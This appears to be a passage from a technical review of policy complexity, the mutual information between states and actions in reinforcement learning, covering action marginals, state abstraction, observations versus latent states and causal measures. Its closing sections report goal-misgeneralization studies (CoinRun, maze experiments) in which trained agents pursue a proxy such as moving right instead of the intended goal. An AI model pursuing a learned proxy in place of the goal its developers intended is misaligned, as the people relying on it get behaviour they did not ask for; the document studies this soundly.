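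We can recover the action frequencies from these two numbers. If the agent always makes the correct move, as it nearly does in this setting, 1.35 bits means that about 39% of its moves are downward, and 3.22 bits means that about 11% are upward. The goal is on the diagonal, so rightward and leftward moves should have the same two frequencies, and the four do add up to 100%. The difference between the two cells therefore comes entirely from how common each move is elsewhere.

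The goal's position matters in the same way for longer routes. Going from the corner to the centre takes four moves, as does going back, but the first journey requires 5.42 bits and the second 1.42. With the goal in the corner, the agent needs only two of its four actions, and in most cells either will do, so it can mostly follow its overall action frequencies. With the goal in the centre, the agent uses all four directions equally often and has to select the right ones for each cell. Archer and colleagues add that the walls help with the corner goal by stopping an agent that would otherwise overshoot.

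### The loop from the policy to the cost

When d comes from the policy's own behaviour, changing the policy in one state can change the information cost in all the others. Suppose the robot begins in a cell with two doors. The left door leads to the lamp corridor, a route of 11 decisions: a left turn, nine steps forward and a turn at the lamp. The door ahead leads to a plain passage, which reaches the goal in 20 steps forward. The robot takes the left door with probability q and always obeys the lamp.

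If q is 1, one action in 22 is a right turn, so turning right on green takes log₂ 22 = 4.46 bits. If q is 0.5, one action in 62 is a right turn, and the figure is 5.95 bits. At q = 0.1 it is 8.58 bits. The robot responds to the green lamp in the same way in all three cases. Only its behaviour at the doors differs, which changes how often it meets the lamp and therefore the marginal action distribution.

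Under a mutual-information penalty, ordinary value iteration cannot update each state independently, because p(a) depends on the policy in every state. If the state distribution d also depends on the policy, changing the policy changes the weights in p(a) too.

Leibfried and Grau-Moya remove the second dependence. Following earlier work, they compute the marginal action distribution from a state distribution that does not change with the policy, and they leave it to future work to make that distribution consistent with how the agent really moves. They then hold the value estimates V fixed and update p(a) and the policy in turn, as in the Blahut-Arimoto algorithm. The policy update is

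π(a|s) ∝ p(a) exp{β[R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a)V(s′)]},

where R is the reward, the sum runs over the next states s′, and a larger β means a weaker penalty. They prove that this converges, with an error that shrinks like 1/M after M rounds, if the starting policy gives every action some probability in every state. The proof covers a single round of value iteration. For the whole procedure, in which V changes too, they can point only to grid worlds where it converged in practice.

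The two doors show why the condition on the starting policy matters. Suppose the robot always takes the plain passage, and p(a) comes from the states it visits. Its turns then have frequency zero, and because the update multiplies by p(a), they stay at zero whatever the reward. The robot can never try the lamp corridor. Suppose it loses 1 unit of reward per step and c per bit. It would lose 11 + 9.15c in total on the lamp route and 20 in the passage, so the lamp route is better whenever c is below 0.98, but the robot never switches to it. A fixed d avoids this problem. With uniform weights over all 31 states, the robot's unused rule for the lamp still contributes to p(a), and a turn adds log₂ 31 = 4.95 bits to the penalty. However, the penalty then no longer measures the mutual information over the states that the robot visits.

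Fox describes the same difficulty for agents that see only part of the world. A forward calculation finds how often each situation arises, and a backward calculation finds the future loss from each action. Each result can be optimal given the other even when the two together are poor. For example, an agent that doesn't attend to some piece of information can't use it, and so has no reason to start attending to it. Fox also found that repeated updates can fail to settle on one policy. Past a certain point, the best policy can alternate over time, and the best unchanging policy becomes unstable.

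Other algorithms keep the loop and recompute everything in each round. In *Transfer-Entropy-Regularized Markov Decision Processes*, a forward pass updates the state distribution and the action frequencies under the current policy, and a backward pass then updates the future costs and the policy. Archer and colleagues recompute the live distribution each time the policy changes. This requires inverting a matrix with a row for every non-goal state, which is easy with 25 cells but would be hard with millions.

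### Two ways to meet the penalty

An agent penalized for I(S;A) can reduce the penalty by responding less to the state or by steering towards states that all require the same action. In the example with two doors, a robot that takes the lamp route and follows the lamp's signal has a complexity of 0.832 bits per decision. If it ignores the signal and always turns left at the lamp, its complexity falls to 0.684 bits, but it misses the goal half the time. If it takes the plain passage instead, its complexity is zero and it always reaches the goal, but it takes nine more steps.

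The robot in the passage would still obey the lamp if someone put it in front of one. With equal weights on all 31 states its complexity is 0.410 bits, against 0.548 for the robot on the lamp route, and the whole of this difference comes from what they do at the doors. So a low complexity over visited states doesn't show that a policy is insensitive to its surroundings. It may only show that the policy stays away from the places where it would have to be sensitive. (Comparing policies on one common state distribution would expose this.)

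Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021) deliberately used steering in *Robust Predictable Control*. They penalize the information that the agent's internal representations carry about the whole sequence of states, rather than I(S;A) itself, and count only what the agent could not predict from its previous representation and action. In the corridor, the penalty for an agent that predicts well would be almost zero for the nine steps forward and about one bit for the lamp. They subtract this penalty from the reward, so the agent benefits from visiting states it can predict well.

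In a simulated driving task where the agent could overtake by using the oncoming lane, agents with a tighter limit on information overtook fewer cars. In a second task, where they had to stay in lane, they left a longer gap to the car in front. The second result is clearer evidence that a policy can reduce the information it uses by changing which states it visits. The number of bits per observation rose when another car was within 15 metres. The agent still responded to nearby cars, but it encountered fewer of them because it kept more than 30 metres away.

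It is less clear how much steering contributed to the method's rewards. On a simulated walking task with a limit of 0.3 bits per observation, the method achieved a return of 3,562, while two simpler methods achieved around 530. One of those two also included the information penalty in its reward, so it could gain from steering, and the other did not. Since they scored about the same, being able to steer seems to have helped little on this task without the ability to predict.

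### Running estimates during training

An algorithm that learns from experience is not given d or p(a), so it must estimate both while the policy is changing. Malloy, Sims and colleagues (2020), in *Deep RL with Information Constrained Policies*, define the action marginal using the stationary distribution, which they assume exists and is unique. In practice, they keep a running estimate of the marginal's mean and variance. At every step, the algorithm moves this estimate slightly towards the mean and variance that the policy outputs for the robot's continuous action. They show that the estimate approaches the mean and variance of the true marginal as the distribution of visited states approaches the stationary distribution, if the size of the adjustments shrinks to zero, although they did not shrink it in their experiments.

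The penalty mixes two state distributions, because the running estimate of the action marginal reflects recent states while the rest of the algorithm averages over a replay memory. The memory holds a million steps and the longest training runs were a million steps, so it never discarded any, and the average still includes states from the start of training. The penalty therefore equals the mutual information over the memory plus the divergence between the memory's action marginal and the running one. This divergence should be small once the policy has been stable for a long time, and larger while it is still changing.

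Wu and Sims use a running estimate for discrete actions in their algorithm, MI-SARSA. It builds on SARSA, a standard method that revises its estimate of an action's value after each step, using the reward and the next action. Their prior starts out uniform, and after each action aₜ it becomes

pₜ₊₁(a) = (1 − λ)pₜ(a) + λ·1[a = aₜ],

where the last factor is 1 for the action just taken and 0 for the others. The prior thus depends mostly on the last 1/λ or so actions. The algorithm then subtracts β[log π(aₜ|sₜ) − log p(aₜ)] from the reward, with β now standing for the strength of the penalty.

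In the pseudocode, the algorithm updates the prior with the new action before computing the penalty. The action's prior probability is therefore at least λ, and its information contribution is at most log₂(1/λ). With λ = 0.1, this limit is 3.32 bits, but the corridor robot's turn at the lamp should contribute 4.32 bits over an episode. A smaller λ raises the limit but makes the prior slower to adjust when the policy changes.

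To measure complexity, Wu and Sims trained each agent for 1,000 episodes, ran it for another 100, and averaged log π(a|s) − log p(a) over the state-action pairs it visited. They repeated this with 50 random seeds at each penalty strength. This average differs from the quantity used in training, which discounts the penalty as part of the reward, because it counts all visited pairs equally. For the corridor robot with a discount of 0.9, the two weightings give 0.385 and 0.569 bits. Each agent's complexity also depends on which cells it visits. Two agents can therefore differ in complexity because they respond differently to the same cells or because they visit different cells, and Wu and Sims's plot of return against complexity does not separate these effects.

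The same question comes up in Wu and Sims's test on altered maps, in which each agent went through 20 versions of the frozen lake or the cliff edge in a row, with 100 episodes in each. At each switch, they compared the average return over the first 20 episodes in the new environment with that over the last 20 in the old one. Returns dropped less under a heavier penalty, and under the heaviest penalties they sometimes rose. Wu and Sims warn against reading a rise as successful transfer, since those agents learned so slowly that they were still improving when the environment changed.

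They explain the smaller drops by saying that penalized agents share action preferences across states and so depend less on the details of one map. This is plausible, but for these tests they report only returns, not policy complexity before and after a switch. The agents might instead have kept to parts of the map where one action is nearly always right and a moved hole matters less. Measuring complexity on each agent's own route would not distinguish these explanations either, because a new map changes the route, and so the measured complexity, before the agent has learned anything. For example, moving the corridor robot from the nine-cell corridor to the 19-cell one lowers its complexity from 0.569 to 0.336 bits per decision on the first run, even though it still responds to the lamp in the same way.

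## Choosing the state variable: merged states, observations and latent states

In the examples so far, S was the colour of the lamp, or the colour together with the robot's place in the corridor. A researcher could also take S to be the pixels in the robot's camera image, or the list of positions, light levels and sensor errors that a simulator stores. I(S;A) can differ between these choices even though the robot and the room stay the same.

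### Merging and splitting states

A coarse-graining C = f(S) gives each state a label, and states with the same label form a group. Anyone who knows the state also knows its label, so the label adds no information about the action. The earlier pooling rule therefore applies, with groups in place of environments:

I(S;A) = I(C;A) + I(S;A|C).

The last term is the mutual information within each group, averaged over the groups. It is never negative, so merging states cannot raise the value. The value stays the same exactly when all the states in each group have the same action distribution, ignoring states of zero weight.

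The corridor robot, for example, has a complexity of 0.569 bits per decision. It goes forward in all nine corridor cells, so merging them doesn't change the complexity. If we instead merge the two junction states, red and green, we lose 1 bit on a tenth of the decisions, so the complexity falls to 0.469 bits.

The lost term also bounds how much reward a policy can lose by using the labels alone. *Learning Transferable Concepts in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020) considers policies that receive a learned label, or "concept", in place of the full state. Within each task, it derives an upper bound, proportional to I(S;A|C), on how much less reward such a policy earns than the optimal one.

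Splitting a state into copies that the policy treats alike reverses such a merge, so it doesn't change the policy complexity either. Suppose the walls around the lamp come in 100 equally likely textures, which the obedient robot ignores. There are now 200 states, and their entropy rises from 1 bit to 7.64 bits, but the robot's policy complexity is still 1 bit.

This only works if the copies share the weight of the original state. Suppose a researcher lists nine shades of red and one of green as ten states and weights them equally. Red then has nine times the weight of green, and the obedient robot's complexity falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits. Uniform weights aren't neutral, because they give more total weight to the parts of the environment that the researcher has divided more finely.

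Extra states also make complexity harder to estimate. A coin-tossing robot has a true complexity of zero with or without the textures. But an estimate computed directly from the frequencies in 4,000 turns would be about 0.04 bits with 200 states and 0.0002 bits with two, according to the approximation for sampling error given earlier.

At the other extreme, leaving out a variable can reduce the mutual information to zero. Suppose the walls are either striped or plain, and the robot turns left if the lamp and the wall match (red with striped, or green with plain) and right otherwise. If all four combinations are equally likely and the state includes both the lamp colour and the wall pattern, the state determines the turn and I(S;A) is 1 bit. If the state is only the lamp colour, I(S;A) is 0 bits, because the robot turns left half the time whether the lamp is red or green. The wall pattern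 alone also gives 0 bits.

### The coarse action rule depends on the state distribution

Under a coarse description, the policy is an average. The probability of action a given label c is

π_d(a|c) = Σₛ d(s) π(a|s) / Σₛ d(s),

where both sums run over the states in group c. The subscript is there because the result depends on d. If some of the states in a group become more common relative to the others, π_d changes even though π does not.

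The robot that compares the lamp with the wall is an extreme example of this. We keep the two colours equally likely and independent of the wall, and vary only the share of striped walls.

| Share of striped walls | Left turns on red | Left turns on green | I(S;A), colour and wall (bits) | I(C;A), colour alone (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 90% | 10% | 1 | 0.531 |
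| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 90% | 1 | 0.531 |
| 0 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

In a building where 90% of the walls are striped, someone who records only the colour and the turn cannot tell this robot from the one that obeys the lamp 90% of the time. If the robot then moves to a building where 10% of the walls are striped, it appears to have learned to disobey, even though its rule and the frequency of each colour have not changed.

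The last column also dips in the middle, which cannot happen under a fixed policy. Here the apparent policy varies while the weights on the colours stay the same. So if a researcher pools data from two environments and gets less than the average of the two separate values, the policy as a function of the chosen state must differ between them. Either the agent behaves differently in the two environments or the state leaves out something that affects its actions.

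### Observations and latent states

A policy acts on an observation O, such as a camera image, while a researcher may be more interested in a latent state Z, such as the true colour of the lamp. Suppose Z affects the action only through O. The same decomposition then holds, with the observation in place of the state and the latent state in place of the label:

I(O;A) = I(Z;A) + I(O;A|Z).

So I(Z;A) is at most I(O;A). This is the data-processing inequality: processing a signal cannot add information about its source. The two values are equal exactly when the observation carries no information about the action beyond what the latent state already gives. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, prove the same condition for codes that a network computes from observations. (Their introductory statement of the inequality gives a different condition, that the two ends of the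 chain are independent given the middle, but every such chain satisfies that.)

Suppose the robot's sensor misreads the lamp 10% of the time and the robot always obeys the sensor. Then I(O;A), which uses the observation, is 1 bit, and I(Z;A), which uses the lamp, is 0.531 bits. A second robot has a perfect sensor, but its steering slips and sends it the wrong way 10% of the time. For this robot, I(O;A) and I(Z;A) are both 0.531 bits. Both robots respond to the lamp in the same way, and only the observation shows that the first one always obeys its sensor.

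A third robot ignores the lamp and turns left whenever one flickering pixel in its camera image is brighter than usual, which happens half the time. I(O;A) is 1 bit because the pixels determine the action, and I(Z;A) is 0 because the robot turns left half the time whatever the lamp's colour. The choice of state variable also matters for a policy that draws its actions with a pseudo-random number generator. If S includes the generator's internal state, S determines the action, and I(S;A) rises to H(A).

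Let W be everything that the simulator stores, including the random numbers behind the sensor's errors and the flickering pixel, but not the random numbers that the policy draws. The observation is then a function of W. States of W with the same observation have the same action distribution, so merging them loses no information about the action, and I(W;A) = I(O;A). If I(Z;A) is lower than I(O;A), Z omits some part of W that affects the robot's actions. For the first robot, this part is whether the sensor erred, and for the third it is the flicker.

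The inequality can fail when the policy has memory. Suppose the lamp stands at the entrance to the corridor and the junction is bare. A robot that remembers the lamp's colour turns correctly, so at the junction I(Z;A) is 1 bit, where Z is the colour, while I(O;A) is 0. The inequality holds again if the observation includes the robot's memory.

Many policies also convert the observation into an internal code and choose the action from that code. The same argument applies to the chain from observation to code to action, so the code has at least as much mutual information with the action as the observation does. It has strictly more if the policy acts on noise that arises in the code.

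### What published studies count as the state

Ghazi-Zahedi, Haeufle and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating Morphological Computation in Muscle and DC-motor Driven Models of Human Hopping*, treat the sensor input and the state of the world as separate variables. They simulate a hopping leg driven by either a muscle or an electric motor. They measure the controller's complexity by the mutual information between the sensor signal and the control signal. They subtract this from the mutual information between successive states of the world to estimate how much of the behaviour comes from the body rather than the controller.

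The table compares their choice of state with those in three studies from earlier sections.

| Study | What counts as the state | Number of states | Actions | Left out of the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gershman and Lai | Which image is on the screen | 2 to 6 per block | 3 responses | How often the person has seen the image |
| Gershman and Lak | Side and contrast of a striped pattern | 9 | Report left or right | Which side currently pays double |
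| Wu and Sims | The agent's grid cell | 64 or 48 | 4 moves | Position of the hazards |
| Ghazi-Zahedi and colleagues | Muscle force, or the body's position and velocity | 300 bins per variable | Muscle stimulation or motor voltage | Earlier force, or the target position and velocity |

In Wu and Sims's grid worlds, the agent observes only its location, so the state and the observation are the same. The state omits the hazards, but a trained agent cannot see them either, and including them would not raise the mutual information for a fixed policy.

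The mice in Gershman and Lak's study had access to more than the stated variable. In some blocks of trials, a correct response to one stimulus earned twice as much water as a correct response to the other, and the blocks alternated. Suppose a mouse shown a very faint pattern chooses right 70% of the time when right pays double and 30% of the time when left does. If both kinds of block are equally common, it chooses each side half the time overall, so its choices on these trials look random when the state omits the block. Adding the block to the state would raise the mutual information on these trials by 0.119 bits.

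The finding that the animals performed near-optimally, a median of 3.1% from the best attainable reward, also depends on the choice of state variable. Gershman and Lak computed the complexity and the best attainable reward with the stimulus as the state, and including the block in the state could change both.

Contrast is also a latent state, because a mouse acts on the contrast it perceives, which can differ from the actual contrast. An animal with blurred vision that responds consistently to what it sees can have the same I(S;A) as one with sharp vision that responds erratically, like the robots with the bad sensor and the slipping steering. Gershman and Lak allow for some of this uncertainty by smoothing the reward values across neighbouring contrasts when they fit their model. Even so, a low I(S;A) on faint patterns is weak evidence that the policy is limited, because poor vision could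 also produce it.

The hopping models raise a different problem, because the recorded state is not quite what the controllers use. The muscle's controller computes its stimulation from the force 15 milliseconds earlier, while S is the current force. The same force can occur while the leg is loading and while it is unloading, with a different force 15 milliseconds before, so a deterministic controller can look partly random. The motor's controller compares the current position and velocity with a recorded hop, and S does not include the point that the recording has reached. Since the muscle and the motor also have different sensors, a difference in I(S;A) between them reflects what each controller senses as well as how it responds. (The 300 bins affect the values too, as they do for any continuous variable.)

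### Letting an algorithm merge the states

All of these studies fixed the state in advance. Abel, Arumugam and colleagues (2019), in *State Abstraction as Compression in Apprenticeship Learning*, instead have an algorithm decide which states to merge. The algorithm is given an expert's policy π_E and looks for a small set of labels from which a learner could act almost as well. It tries to minimize

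H(C) + β Σₛ d(s) D(π_E(·|s)‖π_C(·|f(s))),

where H(C) is the entropy of the labels, π_C is a policy that sees only the label, and a larger β puts more weight on copying the expert. The weights d come from the states that the expert visits. Abel and colleagues call them a stationary distribution, but their formula is for discounted occupancy.

The algorithm, DIBS, starts with random labels and repeats two steps. It first gives each state the label c with the highest value of log d(c) − β D(π_E(·|s)‖π_C(·|c)), which is higher for labels that are common and whose policy resembles the expert's in that state. It then sets π_C for each label to the expert's average policy over the states with that label, weighted by d. This average is the coarse action rule π_d from above, so the labels and the policy both depend on the expert's state distribution.

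With π_C equal to this average, the divergence term is exactly I(S;A|C), the information that merging loses. The objective then becomes

H(C) + β[I(S;A) − I(C;A)],

where A is the expert's action. DIBS therefore looks for labels that have low entropy but preserve the expert's policy complexity. Take the obedient robot as the expert, with two colours and two irrelevant textures, all equally likely. Keeping all four states costs 2, merging the textures costs 1, and merging everything costs β. Merging the textures is always an improvement, and it is worth keeping the colours apart only if β is above 1.

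The threshold of 1 holds for any expert. Since H(C) is at least I(C;A), no set of labels can do better than a single group when β is 1 or less. This helps to explain a result from Abel and colleagues, who tested DIBS and a variant, SIBS, on Four Rooms, an 11-by-11 grid divided by walls into four rooms, with a goal in one corner. SIBS assigns labels at random with learned probabilities and replaces H(C) with I(S;C), which is also at least I(C;A), by the data-processing inequality. Its policies did not improve until β reached 1. A single group is the correct answer below 1, though Abel and colleagues suspected that the search was harder for SIBS. DIBS found better policies at lower values of β, which means that it had stopped at local minima.

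DIBS found four groups at β = 1 and nine at β = 20, and either was enough to solve the task. Even two groups allowed a policy nearly as good as the expert's, while a single group lost about 0.45 in value, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Abel and colleagues attribute the larger number of groups at high β to the weaker pressure to compress. However, their expert follows an optimal policy with a 5% chance of a random move. If it prefers a single move in each cell, it has at most four different action distributions, and merging cells with the same distribution would lower H(C) at no loss. The additional groups would then be another sign that the search had stopped early.

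Abel and colleagues give two reasons not to merge states into one label per action. Such labels don't exist if the expert's policy is random, and merging so aggressively can make a good policy harder to learn, so the labels that preserve a finished policy's complexity may not be the ones a learner needs.

*Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (Rosas, 2026) builds labels for learning and planning. The labels have to preserve the consequences of actions, so the method compares the reward and next states that follow from each state and action, without using an expert. It starts with a coarse set of labels and refines them once the remaining learning error has fallen to about the size of the error the labels cause. At the first stage with optimal performance in Rosas's version of Four Rooms, the labels carried as much information as 37% of the original states would if all were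 equally likely. Abel and colleagues' four groups equal about 3% of the number of cells in their grid. The grids and the ways of counting differ, but much of the gap probably comes from what the labels have to preserve.

Rosas merges actions as well as states, because I(S;A) depends on how both are described. For example, a walker standing on its left leg moves its right leg, and vice versa. If the actions are "move left leg" and "move right leg", its policy complexity is 1 bit. If the action is described as "advance the free leg", the walker always does the same thing and its complexity is 0. On Taxi, a benchmark in which a car picks up and drops off a passenger, most of the compression came from the actions. Merging kept an effective 67% of the states but only 24% of the actions.

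### Task-relevant variables

Pacelli and Majumdar (2020), in *Learning Task-Driven Control Policies via Information Bottlenecks*, also learn what the policy acts on, but for robots with cameras. One neural network turns each observation, together with its own previous output, into a handful of task-relevant variables X̃. A second network chooses the action from these variables. Training minimizes

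β E[cost] + Σₜ I(Xₜ;X̃ₜ),

where Xₜ is the latent state at step t, taken from the simulator. The state affects the action only through X̃ₜ, so I(Xₜ;Aₜ) is at most I(Xₜ;X̃ₜ). The penalty is therefore an upper bound on policy complexity at each step, with the latent state as S. In practice the bound is approximate, because they use a neural network to estimate the information and it tends to underestimate it. Pacelli and Majumdar (2018), in *Task-Driven Estimation and Control via Information Bottlenecks*, had introduced task-relevant variables for robots with a known model of their sensors and movement.

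In one of the 2020 tests, a robot moves along a line between a wall and a lava pit and has five steps to reach a target. Under a policy trained without the penalty, the robot drove straight to the target. Under the penalized policy, it first drove into the wall, wherever it had started, and then moved a fixed distance to the right. Hitting the wall puts every run in the same state, after which the robot needs no information about its position. The penalized policy's average cost was slightly higher with accurate sensors (36.2 against 31.0) but much lower with very noisy ones (37.4 against 172.4).

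In a second test, a robot had to catch a ball using camera images, and Pacelli and Majumdar changed the wall behind the ball after training. The penalized policy did better on six of seven new backgrounds, although on three of them its cost was still between 80 and 166, compared with 18.6 in training. A conference reviewer of their paper objected that the latent state contains only the positions and velocities of the robot and the ball. A policy can respond to the background without raising I(X;X̃), so the penalty does not discourage this. The reviewer asked why they had not placed the penalty on the observation.

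The objection is right, but penalizing the observation would not have been enough either, because the wall was the same brick throughout training and a feature that never varies contributes nothing to mutual information. The penalty may have helped less directly, by making the network add noise to X̃. A policy that works despite this noise may also cope with other disturbances.

The third test fits the theory better, because the irrelevant variable was part of the state. A robot arm had to lift a mug, whose rotation matters little except for the handle. Pacelli and Majumdar trained the arm on a quarter of all rotations and tested it on the full range. The failure rate rose from 9.4% to 13.2% with the penalty and from 10.7% to 18.2% without it. The two increases differ by 3.7 percentage points, with a standard error of about 2.1 for 1,000 trials per condition, so the evidence is suggestive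 at best. The mug's position does matter for the task, and when it varied more than in training, both policies failed more than a third of the time.

*Robust Control Under Uncertainty via Bounded Rationality and Differential Privacy* (Pacelli and Majumdar, 2021) later limited the use of state information through differential privacy, which requires that the probabilities of the actions change little when the state estimate changes little. Unlike a limit on mutual information, this requirement does not depend on the state distribution, because it has to hold for every pair of nearby states, however rare.

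More recent work tends to place the bottleneck on the observation or on a code computed from it. Gu and colleagues compress a window of recent observations and actions into a code for a hidden property of the environment, such as the load a robot carries. They distinguish a code that preserves all the available information about this property from one that preserves enough to act optimally. For example, if two loads require the same motor commands, the second kind of code can merge them. On simulated control tasks with changing physical parameters, their method matched or beat the alternatives they tried. In robot manipulation, *Beyond Action Residuals* (2026) adds a compact code between a trained policy's processed observation and its actions, then improves the policy by learning adjustments to the code. *IronMan* (2026) applies an information constraint to features from video, which mixes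 details that matter for control with many that do not.

Compression can also remove information the policy needs. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two ways of limiting visual information on LIBERO, a set of robot manipulation tasks. A fixed budget of visual tokens, which the network fills according to the instruction, raised the average success rate from 83.2% to 97.0%. A general penalty on information, similar to the ones above, lowered the success rate. On one group of tasks, a policy with the penalty and no token budget could still identify the task with 99.9% accuracy but completed it only 33.6% of the time. Identifying the task takes only a few bits, and the penalty had removed the visual detail the robot needed to carry it out.

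## Variables that coincide in training and separate later

The examples so far changed either the state distribution or the state variable. The two interact when features of the environment occur together, because the state distribution then determines whether the actions show which feature the policy uses.

Suppose somebody paints an arrow on the floor in front of the lamp. The arrow points left whenever the lamp is red and right whenever it is green, and both colours are equally common. One robot follows only the lamp, and another follows only the arrow. Both turn left on red and right on green, so each robot's turns carry 1 bit about the lamp and 1 bit about the arrow. Because the robots produce identical data, no statistic computed from these turns can distinguish them.

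Now suppose the arrow still points each way half the time but agrees with the lamp only in a share r of cases. For the robot that follows the arrow,

I(lamp;A) = 1 − h(r),

where h is the entropy of a two-way choice, as in the corridor example.

The table gives the information in this robot's turns, in bits. The last two columns show what each feature adds once the other is known.

| Lamp and arrow agree | Lamp | Arrow | Arrow, given the lamp | Lamp, given the arrow |
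|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 95% | 0.714 | 1 | 0.286 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.189 | 1 | 0.811 | 0 |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0% | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The robot follows the same rule in every row. A researcher who used the lamp's colour as the state would get 1 bit in the first row and 0 bits in the fourth, and might conclude that the robot had stopped responding to the lamp, although it never had responded to it. At 95% agreement, the robot looks like one that obeys the lamp but makes a mistake on one turn in twenty. In the last row, the arrow always points the wrong way, so the robot disobeys the lamp on every turn. I(lamp;A) is nevertheless back at 1 bit, so an unchanged value does not prove that the policy still does what it did in training.

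### Conditional mutual information and its ceiling

The conditional mutual information I(X;A|Y) measures how much information a feature X adds about the action A once Y is known. It equals the information lost by merging states. When the arrow and the lamp agree 95% of the time, the arrow adds 0.286 bits to what the lamp explains, and the lamp adds nothing once the arrow is known, so we can tell that the robot follows the arrow. For the robot that follows the lamp, the two values are swapped.

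A policy can also use both features. Suppose a third robot follows the lamp and the arrow when they agree and tosses a coin when they don't. If they agree half the time, either feature alone gives 0.189 bits about the action, and adding the other gives 0.311 more. If they always agree, this robot is indistinguishable from the other two.

The conditional mutual information depends on how often the features disagree. When the lamp and arrow agree 95% of the time, knowing the lamp leaves 0.286 bits of uncertainty about the arrow, which is the upper limit for any policy. At 99.9% agreement the limit falls to 0.011 bits, although the robot relies on the arrow as completely as before. A small value is therefore weak evidence that a policy ignores a feature, unless the limit is much higher.

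When the lamp and the arrow always agree, the ceiling is zero. The lamp is red every time the arrow points left, so among those cases it cannot vary with the turn. Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues (2012), in *Quantifying causal influences*, give this as a reason not to use conditional mutual information as a general measure of causal strength, because if one variable is a copy of another, the value is zero however strongly the copy influences the outcome. More data of the same kind would not help, since it would still include no red lamp with an arrow to the right. Janzing and colleagues note that one cannot learn from observational data how the outcome responds to a combination of inputs that never occurs, even when one knows which variables influence which.

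### Why setting the features independently works

A researcher who controls the room can choose the arrow's direction by coin toss, whatever the colour of the lamp, so that all four combinations occur. When the lamp is red and the arrow points right, the first robot turns left and the second turns right. A single turn is then enough to tell them apart, if we know that each follows one of the two features without error. The policy π(a|lamp, arrow) already defined action probabilities for this combination, but the combination had zero probability in the training distribution.

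Rahimzamani and Kannan (2017), in *Potential Conditional Mutual Information*, measure conditional mutual information after replacing the observed distribution of the inputs with a chosen one, while keeping the rule that produces the output. If the chosen distribution gives every combination of inputs nonzero probability, the conditional mutual information is zero exactly when the output does not depend on the feature in question.

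They started from a problem with gene-expression data, where their inferences about which genes influence which got worse as they collected more data. The cells were settling into equilibrium, so later measurements barely varied. In a simulation, they took 1,000 varied samples and added as many as 20,000 more in which every variable was zero. Ordinary conditional mutual information fell towards zero, while their version of it stayed about the same.

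However, their estimator reweights samples, and their proof that it converges assumes the data cover everything the chosen distribution covers. Reweighting could therefore help at 95% agreement, by giving more weight to the few cases where the lamp and arrow differ. At 100% agreement there are no such cases to reweight, so someone has to create them.

Other measures include the intervention in their definitions. Ay and Polani's *information flow* is mutual information computed with the probabilities that hold after somebody sets the variables, as *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (2020) explains. *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control* (2023) defines a similar quantity and requires the researcher to state how often each value is set. This choice matters again when comparing policies. Janzing and colleagues instead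 measure how much the joint distribution changes when an intervention cuts the link from one variable to another. Cutting the link from the arrow to the second robot and feeding the robot a random arrow changes the distribution by 1 bit, while doing the same with the lamp changes it by 0 bits. These values hold even when the lamp and arrow always agree in the original data, but calculating them requires knowing what the robot would do when they differ.

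### CoinRun

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) describe a well-known experiment with the same structure in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin, the only source of reward. They trained it for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then tested it on levels with the coin in a random place.

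The agent still avoided obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues the wrong goal. To find out what the agent was pursuing, they made the end wall permeable. The agent reached the wall 114 times and went through it every time, which suggests that it had learned to move right rather than to move to the wall. But the network's separate estimate of future reward was highest next to the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

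In Langosco and colleagues' experiment, the coin and the end wall appear on the screen together during training, like the lamp and the arrow. If the agent acts differently near the end of a level, its actions carry similar information about both, and we can't tell from the training data which one it responds to. They did not measure mutual information, so describing the experiment in those terms is an interpretation.

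The rule of moving right is a further problem because an agent can follow it without responding to either. In an Alignment Forum post on the project, Koch, Langosco and colleagues call it an "action space proxy", which no simple feature of the input could have identified. The natural state variable here is whether the coin is to the agent's left or right. In training the coin is always to the right, so this variable has zero entropy and therefore zero mutual information with any policy's actions.

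Moving the coin may not be enough to change this. In a flat level without obstacles, where the agent starts on the far left, an agent that seeks the coin goes right until it touches it, which ends the episode. An agent that always moves right does the same. Both collect every coin, and the coin is never behind them, so the mutual information between the coin's direction and their actions is 0. If a researcher instead places each agent to the left or right of the coin with equal probability, the mutual information is 1 bit for the agent that seeks the coin and still 0 for the agent that always moves right.

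In real CoinRun levels, an agent can miss the coin by passing above or below it, but it also collects many coins by accident. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023), in *CoinRun*, repeated the experiment and found that a standard agent reached the moved coin in 59.13% of 50,000 levels. A script that chose at random among three rightward moves reached it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference to the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava, and they show the agent jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin behind it. Without the script for comparison, the agent's 59% could easily have looked like partial success at seeking the coin.

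Their proprietary method raised the rate to 71.70%. It used unrewarded images from 50 of the new levels to form two hypotheses about the reward, and a person then chose between them. The method therefore also needed levels where the coin was not at the end.

### How much separation training needs

Langosco and colleagues found that the agent learned to seek the coin much more reliably when just 2% of the training levels placed the coin randomly. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level could handle coins placed anywhere.

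Other environments need a larger share of training levels that separate the intended goal from its proxy. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) trained agents in three kinds of maze and varied the share of levels in which the goal and the proxy required different behaviour. In one maze, a mouse has to find cheese that is usually in the top left corner, and the proxy is to go to that corner. With standard training, agents pursued the proxy in two of the mazes until about 10% of levels separated it from the goal. In the third, about 1% was enough. According to their theory, this happens because, when such levels are rare enough, a policy that always pursues the proxy loses so little reward in training that it counts as nearly optimal.

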